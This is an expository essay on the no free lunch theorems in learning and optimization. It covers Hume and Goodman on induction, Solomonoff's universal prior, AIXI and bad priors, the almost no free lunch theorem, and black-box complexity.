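After the learner makes its last mistake, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each finite string of opening digits therefore has at most one continuation that the learner predicts without further mistakes. These strings can be listed, so the learner succeeds on only countably many sequences, whereas the set of all infinite sequences is uncountable. For example, a learner that always predicts 1 succeeds only on sequences that eventually consist entirely of 1s.

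Every learner also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction and never succeeds on the same sequence. But learners are not all equally good in this setting, because for each one there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and at least one more. The better learner uses a sequence s on which the original fails. It starts with the original's predictions and, after each mistake, switches between these and the digits of s. If the true sequence is s, or one that the original can learn, the new learner eventually stops making mistakes. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar argument to conclude that there cannot be a cleverest learning machine.

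Belot then relaxes the definition of success to allow a learner to keep making mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of its predictions that are wrong tends to zero. Each learner now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these sequences still form a **meagre** set, which is small in a topological sense. If a set is meagre, then in a game where two players take turns adding digits to a sequence, the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of the set. Here, on every turn, she adds digits that the learner gets wrong until its error rate reaches a half. Belot obtains similar results for computable learners on computable sequences, and for learners that forecast probabilities.

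Belot concludes that failure is "incomparably more common" than success, but a meagre set can still have probability 1. Suppose each digit is independent, and digit t is 0 with probability 1/t. The proportion of 0s then falls to zero with probability 1, so a learner that always predicts 1 succeeds with probability 1 by the relaxed definition. His results prove that no learner is best, but they do not prove that learners will usually fail.

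### Hume and Goodman

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nothing justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed. Logic does not justify it, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience does not justify it either, because trusting such inferences because they worked before assumes that the future will resemble the past.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald relate the no free lunch theorems to the first half of this argument. The theorems show that a given learner does badly on some possible targets, so logic alone cannot guarantee its success. Ebtekar and colleagues' calculation parallels the second half. They apply the same count to a series of learning problems and find that, if every series is equally likely, solving the earlier problems reveals nothing about the next one. They conclude that a learner's first bias must come from outside its data,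 and propose a bias towards functions with short programs.

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the problem of deciding which pattern in the evidence to continue. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The 19-input example presents the same difficulty. Both f(x) = x and the cubic continue a pattern in the three observations, and the observations do not determine which pattern is right.

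In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert argued that anyone who fits a function to training data and relies on it elsewhere is making an assumption about the physical universe.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that every prediction needs an assumption, but deny that all predictions need the same one. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of wrongly concluding that because every inductive inference requires some assumption, there must be a single assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that they all require. The baker can assume that neighbouring temperatures give similar loaves without assuming anything about emeralds.

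Their reply to Wolpert distinguishes two ways of describing a learner. A **data-only** learner is a fixed rule that turns data into predictions, and must have a bias built in. A **model-dependent** learner also takes a model chosen by the user, which supplies the bias. The model is a hypothesis class for empirical risk minimization, a prior for Bayesian learning, and the list of candidates for cross-validation. A model-dependent method can then be judged by whether it makes good use of whatever model it is given.

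By this standard, cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the most test errors. Suppose both methods train c candidates on half of m independent examples and test them on the other half. Cross-validation's expected error rate is at most √(ln c / m) above that of the best candidate, and anti-cross-validation's is at most the same amount below that of the worst. With ten candidates and 1,000 examples, this margin is about five percentage points. Similarly, picking the member of a class with the most training errors leads towards the worst member.

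These guarantees hold for every target, yet the methods still tie on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that, under the uniform average, the best and worst members of a class can both be expected to have error rates close to 50 per cent. Choosing well or badly then makes almost no difference. Wolpert's error measure also leaves out the training inputs, but this is not the main reason for the tie. With 40 yes-or-no features, equally likely inputs and a million examples, his measure differs from the error over all inputs by less than one in a million on average.

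The guarantees and the tie together imply an asymmetry like the head-to-head distinctions between search algorithms. In the example with ten candidates, cross-validation's expected error rate is never more than about ten percentage points higher than its reverse's, but it can be 90 points lower if one candidate is perfect and another is always wrong. The averages are equal because many small losses offset a few very large wins. Someone who does not know the target therefore has a good reason to prefer cross-validation, even without a prior.

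The reply does less to justify the choice of model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the model needs a justification, which will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions. They agree that this leads back to Hume's problem. The guarantees also assume that the training examples and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, which already links observed cases to unobserved ones.

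Some learners do not separate clearly into a method and a model. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the majority label among the most similar training examples, has no obvious hypothesis class. A deep neural network has one, but functions in that class can typically approximate almost any target closely, so the class is too large for the guarantee to explain why the network predicts well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that the training procedure supplies much of the bias, because it tends to find particularly simple functions among the many that fit the data.

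## Whether a uniform average over all problems bears on real ones

A training procedure that favours simple functions predicts well only if the true functions are usually simple, and under a uniform average over all functions, almost none are. How much the no free lunch theorems matter in practice therefore depends on what the uniform average represents, and writers on the theorems have used it in at least three senses.

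### Belief, ignorance or counting

The uniform average can be read as a belief that every possible function occurs equally often in the world. If that were true, all algorithms would perform equally well in practice. Wolpert accepts this but adds that the conclusion is only as legitimate as the assumption. Critics of the theorems usually attack this reading. For example, Droste, Jansen and Wegener argue in *Perhaps Not a Free Lunch But At Least a Free Appetizer* that the theorem's scenario does not model real-life optimization.

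The average could also express ignorance, on the view that someone who knows nothing about a problem should give every function the same weight. Wolpert came close to this position in 1996. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, he argued that uniform distributions are "the average case (!)" rather than a pathological one.

Equal weights are not neutral, however. Suppose the baker's dial has 51 settings, one degree apart. Under a uniform prior, the probability that scores at neighbouring settings never differ by more than three points is less than one in a trillion. With this prior, the baker is almost certain that her oven is erratic, and smooth scores so far give her no reason to expect more of them. If she really did not know whether the scores were smooth, she would begin to suspect that they were after a few loaves.

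In his 2020 retrospective, Wolpert defends a third reading, which treats the uniform average as a proof tool and not a claim about which problems are likely. For any set of functions, an algorithm's total performance on the set equals a constant minus its total performance on all other functions, and the constant is the same for every algorithm. The textbook proof that every learner fails on some target uses the average in a similar way. In practice, this reading rules out any explanation of why hill climbing beats random search that would apply equally to every function. But an engineer cannot learn from the average how often she will meet functions on which her algorithm does badly.

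### The objection from structure

The main objection to applying the theorems in practice is that real problems come from physical laws and human design, which produce regular functions, and sets of regular functions are not closed under permutation. If these premises are all true, the tie between algorithms does not hold for real problems.

The best-known support for the first two premises comes from physics, in Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016). There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each image, which is far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Yet neural networks with only thousands or millions of parameters classify such images quite well. Lin and colleagues conclude that the rules people care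 about must be a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible rules.

They describe data by a function called the Hamiltonian, which in physics gives the energy of each state of a system. In statistics, it is the negative logarithm of the probability of each possible set of data. Any such function can be approximated by adding up products of the variables, but a general one needs an enormous number of terms. Three features of physical laws reduce that number:

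- **Low polynomial order.** The Hamiltonians of physics typically multiply no more than two to four variables together in any term. The standard model of particle physics has order four.
- **Locality.** Things directly affect only what is next to them, so most of the possible products do not appear.
- **Symmetry.** The same law applies at different places and times, so many terms have the same coefficient.

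Lin and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with a microphone that records air pressure at successive moments. For 1,000 readings, a Hamiltonian of order two has 501,501 coefficients. That number falls to a few thousand if only adjacent readings affect each other directly, and to three if the same rule also applies at every moment.

Human products such as drawings, text and music are harder to treat this way. Lin and colleagues point out that an instruction to draw a cute kitten contains little information, and that artists store only a modest amount of information about cats. They expect human products to be more complex than simple physical systems, but much more like natural data than like random functions. This is plausible, but they have not measured it.

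Simple laws do not always produce simple data. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution can become very complicated if some variables are missing or an observer sees only some arbitrary function of them. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) accepts that locality and symmetry reflect facts about the world, but disputes the emphasis on low polynomial order. It argues that the functions that matter are those that recognise a dog from pixels, and that there is much evidence that human vision relies on higher-order statistics. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning, instead pairs locality with compositionality, in which complex things are built from simpler parts.

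Regular data also does not imply a regular objective function. Lin and colleagues study which functions a network can represent with few parameters, not which functions engineers have to optimize. In cryptography, for example, a cipher is a short program running on ordinary physical hardware, but it is designed so that its output looks random and a key with one wrong digit brings an attacker no closer to the message than any other wrong key. Searching for the key is then a needle-in-a-haystack problem.

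The second premise is therefore true of many problems but not all. The third has a similar exception, since the needle functions are simple but still form a set closed under permutation. With these qualifications, the objection succeeds against treating the uniform average as a belief about real problems.

### Does structure favour any particular algorithm?

Wolpert's first reply is that evidence of a non-uniform P(f) does not by itself "establish anything whatsoever" about which search algorithm to use, because that structure helps only an algorithm that matches it.

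The six-setting oven shows he is right. Suppose the hill climber has found scores of 4 at 200 °C and 7 at 190 °C, so it will try 180 °C next. For each of three assumptions, the table gives the average score at 180 °C and at 210 °C when all functions that fit the assumption and the two known scores are equally likely.

| Assumption about neighbouring settings | Average at 180 °C | Average at 210 °C |
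|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Scores differ by at most 3 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Scores differ by at least 3 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

Both rules break closure under permutation, but only one makes the hill climber's next move a good choice. The claim that the world has structure is therefore not enough to justify preferring hill climbing to its opposite.

The objection from physics is more specific, however. Locality suggests that a small change to a design will often have a small effect, which is a reason to search near good candidates. The reply refutes a vague appeal to structure, but this specific objection has to be judged on the evidence for each problem.

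### Does the match have to be explicit?

Wolpert also complains that few people state the match they rely on. In principle, an algorithm's designer should specify P(f) and a performance measure, then calculate which algorithm does best, but most offer informal arguments instead. He says that even the prior that would justify cross-validation is "quite difficult to express mathematically", although nobody disputes it.

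This is a fair criticism of the explanations, but an algorithm can suit its problems without anyone having written down why. *Randomized Search Heuristics as an Alternative to Exact Optimization* (Wegener, 2004) gives an example. In the 1970s, many people believed that large instances of NP-hard problems, for which no algorithm is known to be fast in every case, were beyond reach. Specialised programs now solve typical instances fast enough, though Wegener adds that it was usually impossible to describe which instances were easy.

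Wolpert would answer, as Hume did, that past success proves nothing about the future without a further assumption. In his example, Professor Smith's choices of search algorithm have usually beaten Professor Jones's. Predicting that Jones will start winning does as well as predicting that Smith will keep winning, when counted over all possible universes.

The counting argument is correct, but it applies to every prediction from experience, such as the prediction that an oven will heat up tomorrow. It therefore gives an engineer no special reason to distrust a search algorithm's track record. If she relies on experience to choose steel for a bridge, she can also rely on it to choose an optimizer without being inconsistent.

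### Does an average over priors restore the tie?

Wolpert's remaining reply concerns the case where the prior P(f) is not uniform but nobody knows what it is. He proves that if one averages uniformly over all possible priors, every algorithm again has the same average performance. An algorithm that does better than average under some priors must do correspondingly worse under the rest.

The proof relies on symmetry. Drawing a prior at random and then drawing a function from that prior gives every function the same overall probability. The average over priors is therefore the uniform average over functions, calculated in two steps, so it cannot provide independent support for that average.

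Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask in response why anyone should assume any distribution over learning situations. They think the move to priors repeats the original argument. If a critic objected to the new average, one could offer a uniform average over distributions of priors, and so on without end.

The average over priors also gives almost no weight to most of what a critic might believe. On the six-setting oven, 95,757 of the 1,771,561 functions, or 5.4 per cent, have neighbouring scores that never differ by more than three points. If every prior is equally likely, more than 99 per cent of priors give these functions a total probability between 5.35 and 5.46 per cent. A baker who thinks there is an even chance that her oven's scores vary this smoothly therefore holds a prior with almost no weight in the average. On this question, averaging over priors, though it sounds more open-minded, is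 nearly equivalent to averaging over functions.

The result is still valid as a count of functions, and Wolpert's retrospective states it in that form. But it answers the objection only if all functions deserve equal treatment, which the critics deny.

### The almost no free lunch theorem

Droste, Jansen and Wegener accepted that no free lunch theorems fail in realistic settings, but proved a related result, the "almost no free lunch theorem", that does not use an average. According to the abstract of *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001), for each function that a search heuristic optimizes efficiently, one can construct many related functions on which the same heuristic does badly.

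Jansen (2012), in *CS4618 Artificial Intelligence I*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact statement. Let the candidates be strings of n binary digits, and let f take whole-number values from 0 to N − 1. For any black-box heuristic, randomized or not, there are at least

N^(2^(n/3) − 1)

functions f′, with values from 0 to N, on which the heuristic fails to find the optimum within 2^(n/3) evaluations, with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−n/3). Exponentially many of them are more complex than f by at most an amount proportional to n. This is true whether complexity means evaluation time, the size of a circuit that computes the function, or Kolmogorov complexity.

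The proof places a new optimum where the heuristic is unlikely to search. Suppose a product has 60 optional features, so n is 60 and there are about 10^18 possible designs. Grouping designs that match on the first 40 features gives 2^40 blocks (about a trillion), each containing 2^20 designs (about a million).

If the heuristic runs on f for 2^20 evaluations, it can enter at most 2^20 of the 2^40 blocks. Its probability of entering a block, averaged over all blocks, is therefore at most 2^20/2^40, or about one in a million. At least one block has a probability no higher than this average. We can change f only inside that block and give one design there the value N, which is higher than any value of f.

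Until the heuristic enters the block, it receives the same scores as it would on f, so it evaluates the same designs. Its chance of entering the block within a million evaluations is therefore still about one in a million. Each of the other designs in the block can have any of the N original values. If the original scores are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, this gives 11^1,048,575 different functions, a number with more than a million digits.

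Most of these functions are patternless inside the block, but some are almost as simple as f because they differ from it only at the hidden optimum. A program for such an f′ needs only the program for f, the 60 digits that identify one design, and a short instruction to return N for that design. The hidden optimum can be any of the million or so designs in the block, so there are about a million such functions.

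The theorem therefore applies even if real functions have short descriptions. Someone who expects f because it is simple cannot rule out f′ as too complex. *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* concludes that heuristics succeed only on functions "giving the right hints", and the hints in f′ lead away from its optimum.

Stricter assumptions do rule out an isolated hidden optimum. Every design in the altered block has neighbours outside it that differ in a single feature. If those neighbours have low scores, the hidden optimum violates any tight limit on steepness. It also violates a low limit on polynomial order, because a formula that singles out one design must multiply all 60 digits together, whereas the Hamiltonians of physics multiply two to four variables. An engineer can therefore rule out these functions if she is sure that either limit holds, but not if she knows only that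 her problem has a simple physical origin.

The theorem also does not determine how far short the heuristic falls on f′. A heuristic that reliably solves f will still find f's best value on f′. The hidden design could be only one point better than that or far better, since the proof works for any value above the maximum of f. Another heuristic might try the hidden design early, so the theorem does not imply that f′ is hard for every algorithm.

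The theorem does not show how often such functions occur. Even 11^1,048,575 functions are a negligible share of all the functions on 60 binary digits, and engineers might hardly ever encounter a trap even though many are possible.

### How often heuristics fail in practice

Both sides accept that no search method is best for every problem and that knowledge of the problem should guide the choice. In the survey *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Igel considers the conditions for a tie between methods unlikely in practice, but still concludes that no universal heuristic performs well. Wegener goes further and expects a generic heuristic to run slower or give worse results than methods developed by algorithm researchers who understand the problem's structure and have worked on it.

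Wegener recommends generic heuristics when a project needs a workable algorithm quickly and has no expert to design a better one, or when the objective function is known only through experiments, such as an engineer's trials of different machine settings. He reports that the heuristics have proved robust and give satisfactory results on many problems. This suggests that the values of the functions people apply them to often guide the search toward good solutions, but he does not say how often the heuristics fail.

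The remaining disagreement is about that frequency. Wolpert suggests investigating it by recording how algorithms perform on randomly chosen real problems and using the results to predict which will do better on new ones. He notes that the predictions would need their own assumption about how the new problems relate to the old. The records may also be wrong, because running a generic heuristic does not reveal whether it has found the optimum. A failed run on a function with a hidden optimum looks exactly like a successful run on the original function, so a user may record failures as successes. Researchers can detect these failures only on problems whose optimum they know from some other method, and those problems may not be typical of the ones for which people use generic heuristics.

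## Simplicity priors and universal induction

An engineer who rejects the uniform average has to choose another prior. An assumption about one kind of structure, such as a limit on steepness, suits some problems and fails on others. The **universal prior** is more general because it gives more weight to objects produced by shorter programs, whatever pattern those programs use. Its supporters present it as a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

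### The universal prior and Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict sequences of 0s and 1s with a universal computer, one that can run any program. Suppose the computer's input is a series of fair coin tosses, which it treats as a program. A particular program of ℓ digits then comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the string x:

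M(x) = Σ_p 2^−ℓ(p).

The sum is over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the number of digits the computer reads before it has printed x.

If a 40-bit program prints 010101… forever, every opening stretch of that sequence, however long, has probability at least 2^−40. A typical record of 1,000 coin tosses, which no program much shorter than 1,000 bits can print, has probability about 2^−1,000.

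**Solomonoff induction** uses this prior to predict the next digit. After the string x, the probability of a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). The method keeps every program that fits the data so far, but longer programs start with less weight.

### A bound on total error

Suppose some program p prints the whole sequence and the learner always predicts the more probable digit. When the learner is wrong, the true digit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the prior probability of the observed string falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and never falls below 2^−ℓ(p). The learner therefore makes at most ℓ(p) mistakes, or 40 on the sequence above, even if the sequence never ends.

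For a random source, such as a biased coin, the usual measure of error is **log loss**. A predictor that gave probability r to the digit that occurred loses log₂(1/r) bits, which is 1 bit for r = 1/2 and about 0.15 for r = 0.9. Let μ be the source's true probabilities and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes them. That program is part of the mixture, so M(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) × μ(x), up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives

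expected loss of M − expected loss of μ ≤ K(μ) + constant.

No predictor has a lower expected loss than μ. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, even a predictor that knows this loses about 4,690 bits over 10,000 tosses. If K(μ) is 100, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 100 bits more, plus the constant, regardless of the number of tosses.

One learner can succeed on every sequence that a program prints, because there are only countably many programs. This is consistent with Belot's theorem that every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences.

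### Why no program can compute it

No program can carry out Solomonoff induction. For any program that predicts digits, a second program can run it and print the opposite of each prediction. The first program then gets every digit of the second program's output wrong. Solomonoff induction makes only finitely many mistakes on that output, so its predictions differ from those of every program.

The underlying obstacle is the halting problem, since no general procedure can determine whether a running program will ever print another digit. A computer can run all programs side by side and add to its estimate of M(x) whenever one of them prints x. The estimate rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to tell how far below it the estimate still is. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version that gives each n-digit opening a 2^−n share of the computing time, much as Levin's universal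 search does. A 100-digit predictor then runs about 2^100 times more slowly than it would alone.

### The free lunch in classification

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) applies the universal prior to learning from examples. The inputs are all binary strings of length n, each labeled 0 or 1, and the learner sees all but k of the labels. Under the universal prior, unlike under the uniform average, some learner has an expected error rate below 1/2 on those k inputs if k is fixed and n is large enough.

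The learner in the proof predicts 1 whenever all the training labels are 1. The function that labels every input 1 has a short program, so its probability stays above some fixed level as n grows. Only 2^k − 1 other functions fit the same data. A program for any of them must specify where a 0 appears after a very long run of 1s, so their probabilities shrink towards zero. On all other training data, the learner predicts either always 0 or always 1, whichever has the lower expected error. That error is at most 1/2.

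Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". With n = 20 and k = 10, the learner would see 1,048,566 labels before predicting the other ten, and 20 digits might still be too few for the theorem to apply.

Their second theorem is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its examples, when a biased coin decides whether each input becomes an example. If the examples are a small share of a large and easily described set of inputs, the error rate on the rest is at most about

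2K(f) / m,

where K(f) is the complexity of the true function f, given the inputs, and m is the number of examples. For a function with a 500-bit program and 100,000 examples, this is 1 per cent. The full bound adds constants to the numerator that Lattimore and Hutter expect to be around 100 to 500 bits each.

The proof depends on the fact that random choices cannot be compressed. No input where the learner's function differs from the true one can be an example. Anyone with programs for both functions could therefore work out part of the list of coin tosses that selected the examples. The two programs together have at most 2K(f) bits, and using them to describe the random tosses cannot save more bits than that, apart from constants. The functions therefore cannot differ at many inputs.

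A simplicity prior does not make up for unrepresentative data, so the examples must be selected at random. Suppose the label of each input is its first digit, and the examples are all the inputs that begin with 0. The simplest function that fits them is then likely to be "always 0", which is wrong on every remaining input.

### The free lunch in optimization

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, which Lattimore and Hutter wrote with Tom Everitt, gives each objective function f a probability proportional to 2^−K(f). All algorithms have the same average performance only if functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally probable, and needle-in-a-haystack functions break this condition. The function with its needle at the first point has a program whose length doesn't depend on the size of the search space. For at least one other needle position, the function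 needs a program of at least log₂|X| − 1 bits, or 99 bits when there are 2^100 points. If the search space is large enough, the two functions therefore have different probabilities, and some algorithms do better than others. A longer proof shows that this also holds when performance is measured by the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum.

In the same 2003 paper as his result on functions of bounded description length, Streeter had proved that a free lunch also exists under the universal prior, but his conditions were more technical.

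These theorems establish that the free lunch exists without giving it a minimum size. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter also proved two limits on how large it can be:

- **For an optimizer that a program can run**, the expected number of evaluations grows at least in proportion to |X|. A short program can simulate the optimizer on every function and print one on which it finds the maximum last. This program is only slightly longer than the optimizer's own, so the function's probability does not shrink as the search space grows. For an optimizer with a 100-bit description, the guaranteed average is of the order of |X|/2^100.
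- **For any optimizer at all**, including those that no program can run, the average also grows in proportion to |X|. A needle function needs about log₂|X| digits to specify the needle's position, so each has a probability of at least c/|X| for some constant c. Together, the |X| needle functions have a probability of at least c, and every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find a randomly placed needle.

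Suppose c is one in a million and there are 2^100 candidates. The average number of evaluations is then at least 6 × 10^23, which would take about 20 million years at a billion per second. But rare failures could account for almost all of this average. The theorem is consistent with an optimizer finishing within a hundred evaluations 99 per cent of the time, so the theorem is a weak reason to expect poor results in practice.

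### Why prediction gains more than optimization

The needle functions also show why the same prior helps a predictor more than an optimizer. Suppose a needle function has 1,048,576 points. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere makes a single mistake, at the needle. An optimizer has to find the needle, which takes about half a million evaluations on average. A simple pattern that covers almost all the points is enough for good prediction, but it may not help locate the maximum.

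A sequence predictor also learns each true digit whatever it guesses, while an optimizer learns only the values at the points it chooses. The optimizer may have to decide between a point that would reveal more about the function and one that is more likely to be the maximum, and it has only finitely many evaluations to use what it learns. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone does not measure how hard a function is to optimize, and say they do not know what should replace it.

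### Simplicity depends on the language

The main objection to the universal prior is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most the length of a translator, but the translator can be long. If it has 1,000 digits, a predictor that uses the wrong language may make up to 1,000 extra mistakes. This hardly matters over a billion digits, but the bound allows the predictor to get all of the first 500 wrong.

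The 19-input problem, where the data fit both f(x) = x and a cubic function, is much smaller than that. Someone could design a language in which the cubic has a one-digit program and f(x) = x has a long one, and Occam's razor would then favour the cubic. Ebtekar and colleagues note more generally that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the most probable objects.

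### Agents and the measure of intelligence

The choice of language matters more for an agent that acts. **AIXI**, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that an unsuitable prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, or rule for choosing actions.

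For any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that they call dogmatic. It gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. As long as the agent conforms, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so no evidence ever lowers that weight.

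If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of about 99 per cent, the expected reward for departing from the policy is less than 0.01, because departing can bring a reward only if the environment is normal. If conforming is worth more than 0.01, the agent never departs. It therefore never makes the test that would correct its prior, whereas a predictor with a bad prior is corrected by the next digit it sees.

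If the agent has a fixed lifetime, another prior makes every policy optimal. This prior is based on a computer that requires each program to begin with random digits that scramble the agent's actions, so every action has the same expected result. Leike and Hutter concede that this computer is unnatural and that it no longer makes every policy optimal if the agent's lifetime increases.

These results affect a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a policy π by its expected reward V in every computable environment ν, giving simpler environments more weight:

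Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) V(π, ν).

On a machine with the dogmatic prior for some policy, that policy is close to optimal, so it scores close to the maximum. Any computable policy, even one that always takes the same action, can therefore appear almost perfectly intelligent on a suitable machine. The AIXI agent designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

The measure ranks agents only relative to a chosen machine, so it is not the objective scale that its formula suggests. The ranking may be sensible on an ordinary machine, but Leike and Hutter note that nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural one. Adding deliberate exploration to AIXI reduces its dependence on the prior, but the definition of the score still depends on the machine.

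### Simplicity from an information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the language problem by giving up on an absolute notion of simplicity. They measure simplicity relative to an **information vantage point**, which is everything an observer can already access, such as installed software, stored data and the web. For someone with an internet connection, the text of *Hamlet* is simple because a one-line command retrieves it.

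Formally, a universal computer U can consult a store q that holds this information. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q produces output beginning with x. A rival predictor μ_p runs a program p, which may be of any length. The information that p holds about the data x, beyond what is in q, is the number of bits by which p shortens the description of x:

MI^q(p : x) = log₂(1/M^q(x)) − log₂(1/M^(p,q)(x)),

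where M^(p,q) has access to both p and q. If L is the total log loss, their Theorem 3 is that for every p, q and x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) + constant.

The subtracted term is the information in q that is not in p. It cannot be negative by more than a constant, so the rival's advantage is at most MI^q(p : x) plus a constant. From the observer's vantage point, a rival can beat Solomonoff induction only by as much as its program already reveals about the data, up to that constant. The proof uses a universal predictor with access to p, which does at least as well as μ_p up to a constant, so any advantage over M^q beyond that constant must come from having p.

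For example, a program that contains next year's football results can predict them better than M^q can. Padding a program with a billion unrelated random digits does not improve its predictions. If the observer has already downloaded a program, it is part of q, so its advantage over M^q is at most a constant. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short procedure, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected to create much new information about the data, so an engineer cannot reliably design a much better predictor from what she already has.

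### Whether the theorem justifies the bias

The theorem holds for every sequence, so it does not assume that the world is simple. It is also consistent with no free lunch, because it guarantees only that M^q will do nearly as well as the accessible alternatives, which may all do badly. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure M^q will predict accurately.

However, the theorem supports every vantage point equally. Suppose one observer's store makes f(x) = x easy to retrieve, and another's favours the cubic. Each has the same guarantee against rivals that are easy to retrieve from its own store, yet they predict different labels for input 0. If the labels follow the cubic, the first observer can say only that the second had more information about the data. That information may have been a lucky guess, because the definition of information does not distinguish lucky guesses from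 knowledge.

The guarantee is also weak for small problems. The 16 unknown labels in that example contain about 68 bits, so a constant of a hundred bits would make the bound useless. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that one can choose U to keep the constants small, but then the result depends again on the choice of machine. They acknowledge that if q is finite, their method is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different computer.

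The theorem is also limited to log loss. If the score is instead the number of mistakes, an adversary can make each digit the opposite of what M^q predicts. Over 1,000 digits, M^q makes 1,000 mistakes, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most 500, even though neither program holds significant information about the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such a sequence unnatural because constructing it requires M^q's predictions, which no program can compute. But for the same reason, no predictor that anyone can run has the guarantee in Theorem 3.

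The proposal therefore gives an observer a reason to use all her information and to expect little from a rival built from the same information. It does not explain why patterns that are easy for her to describe should continue. It replaces the problem of choosing a language with the problem of explaining where q comes from.

### Sceptics of simplicity as an explanation

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) raises a related objection to explanations of why neural networks predict well. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly, even when the labels are random, yet they often predict well when the labels are real. Many researchers attribute this to a bias in training towards simple functions, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald did.

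Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this changes the meaning of Occam's razor. In classical learning theory, "simple" describes a whole hypothesis class, and a theorem links the class's limited capacity to a small gap between training error and true error. The guarantee is just as strong if every function in the class is complicated. In the newer explanations, "simple" describes a single function, such as one that is smooth or has a short program. They know of no comparable theorem linking this kind of simplicity to good predictions, and think the word "simplicity" makes the missing step easy to overlook.

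Lattimore and Hutter's bound guarantees a low error rate only if the true function has a short program. It would give the same guarantee in a language that gave short programs to bizarre functions, as long as the true function was one of them. In any language, only a few functions can have short programs, which prevents overfitting. Whether those few include a good approximation to the truth depends on how well the language suits the world.

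Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap, without endorsing any of them. One is to assume that the world is simple, but this is a very strong claim, and it would be circular to use the success of machine learning as evidence for it and then use it to explain that success. Another is to argue that people create simple patterns when they collect and organise data, though this applies less to data such as ordinary text from the internet. The third is to defend a particular bias only for a particular domain, such as photographs, by studying the statistics of its data. This is the easiest to test, but it gives up the generality that made a universal prior attractive.

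## Black-box complexity: how many evaluations a class of problems needs

**Black-box complexity** directly measures the difficulty of optimization as a number of evaluations. It needs no prior because it concerns a guarantee on a chosen class of problems, not an average over all problems. By contrast, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter found that the length of a function's shortest program does not measure how hard the function is to optimize.

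### The best worst case

Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, set out the theory in a report, and a journal version followed in 2006. In their model, an algorithm knows that the objective function f belongs to a class F, but can find out which member it is only by evaluating points. Let T(A, f) be the number of evaluations that algorithm A makes on f, up to and including the first one at an optimal point. The black-box complexity of F is

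min_A max_(f in F) E[T(A, f)],

where E is the expected value over A's random choices. Each algorithm gets the score of its worst function in the class, and the complexity is the best such score.

Three functions on the points A, B and C equal 1 at one point and 0 at the other two. Evaluating the points in the fixed order A, B, C finds the 1 after one, two or three evaluations, depending on the function. A random order takes two evaluations on average for each function. Both algorithms average two evaluations when the three functions are equally likely, but the worst-case expected number is three for the fixed order and two for the random order.

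Computer scientists had already studied this quantity under the name "randomized query complexity". According to *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011), researchers on search heuristics seem to have overlooked the connection.

### Proving that no algorithm can do better

A lower bound must hold for every algorithm, including randomized ones. Yao's minimax principle (1977) makes this manageable because only deterministic algorithms need to be analyzed. For any probability distribution over the functions in the class, no randomized algorithm can guarantee a lower expected number of evaluations than the best deterministic algorithm averages under that distribution.

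This holds because a randomized algorithm is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones. Its average number of evaluations under the distribution is therefore an average of theirs, so it cannot be lower than that of the best deterministic algorithm. Its expected number of evaluations on its worst function is at least as high as this average.

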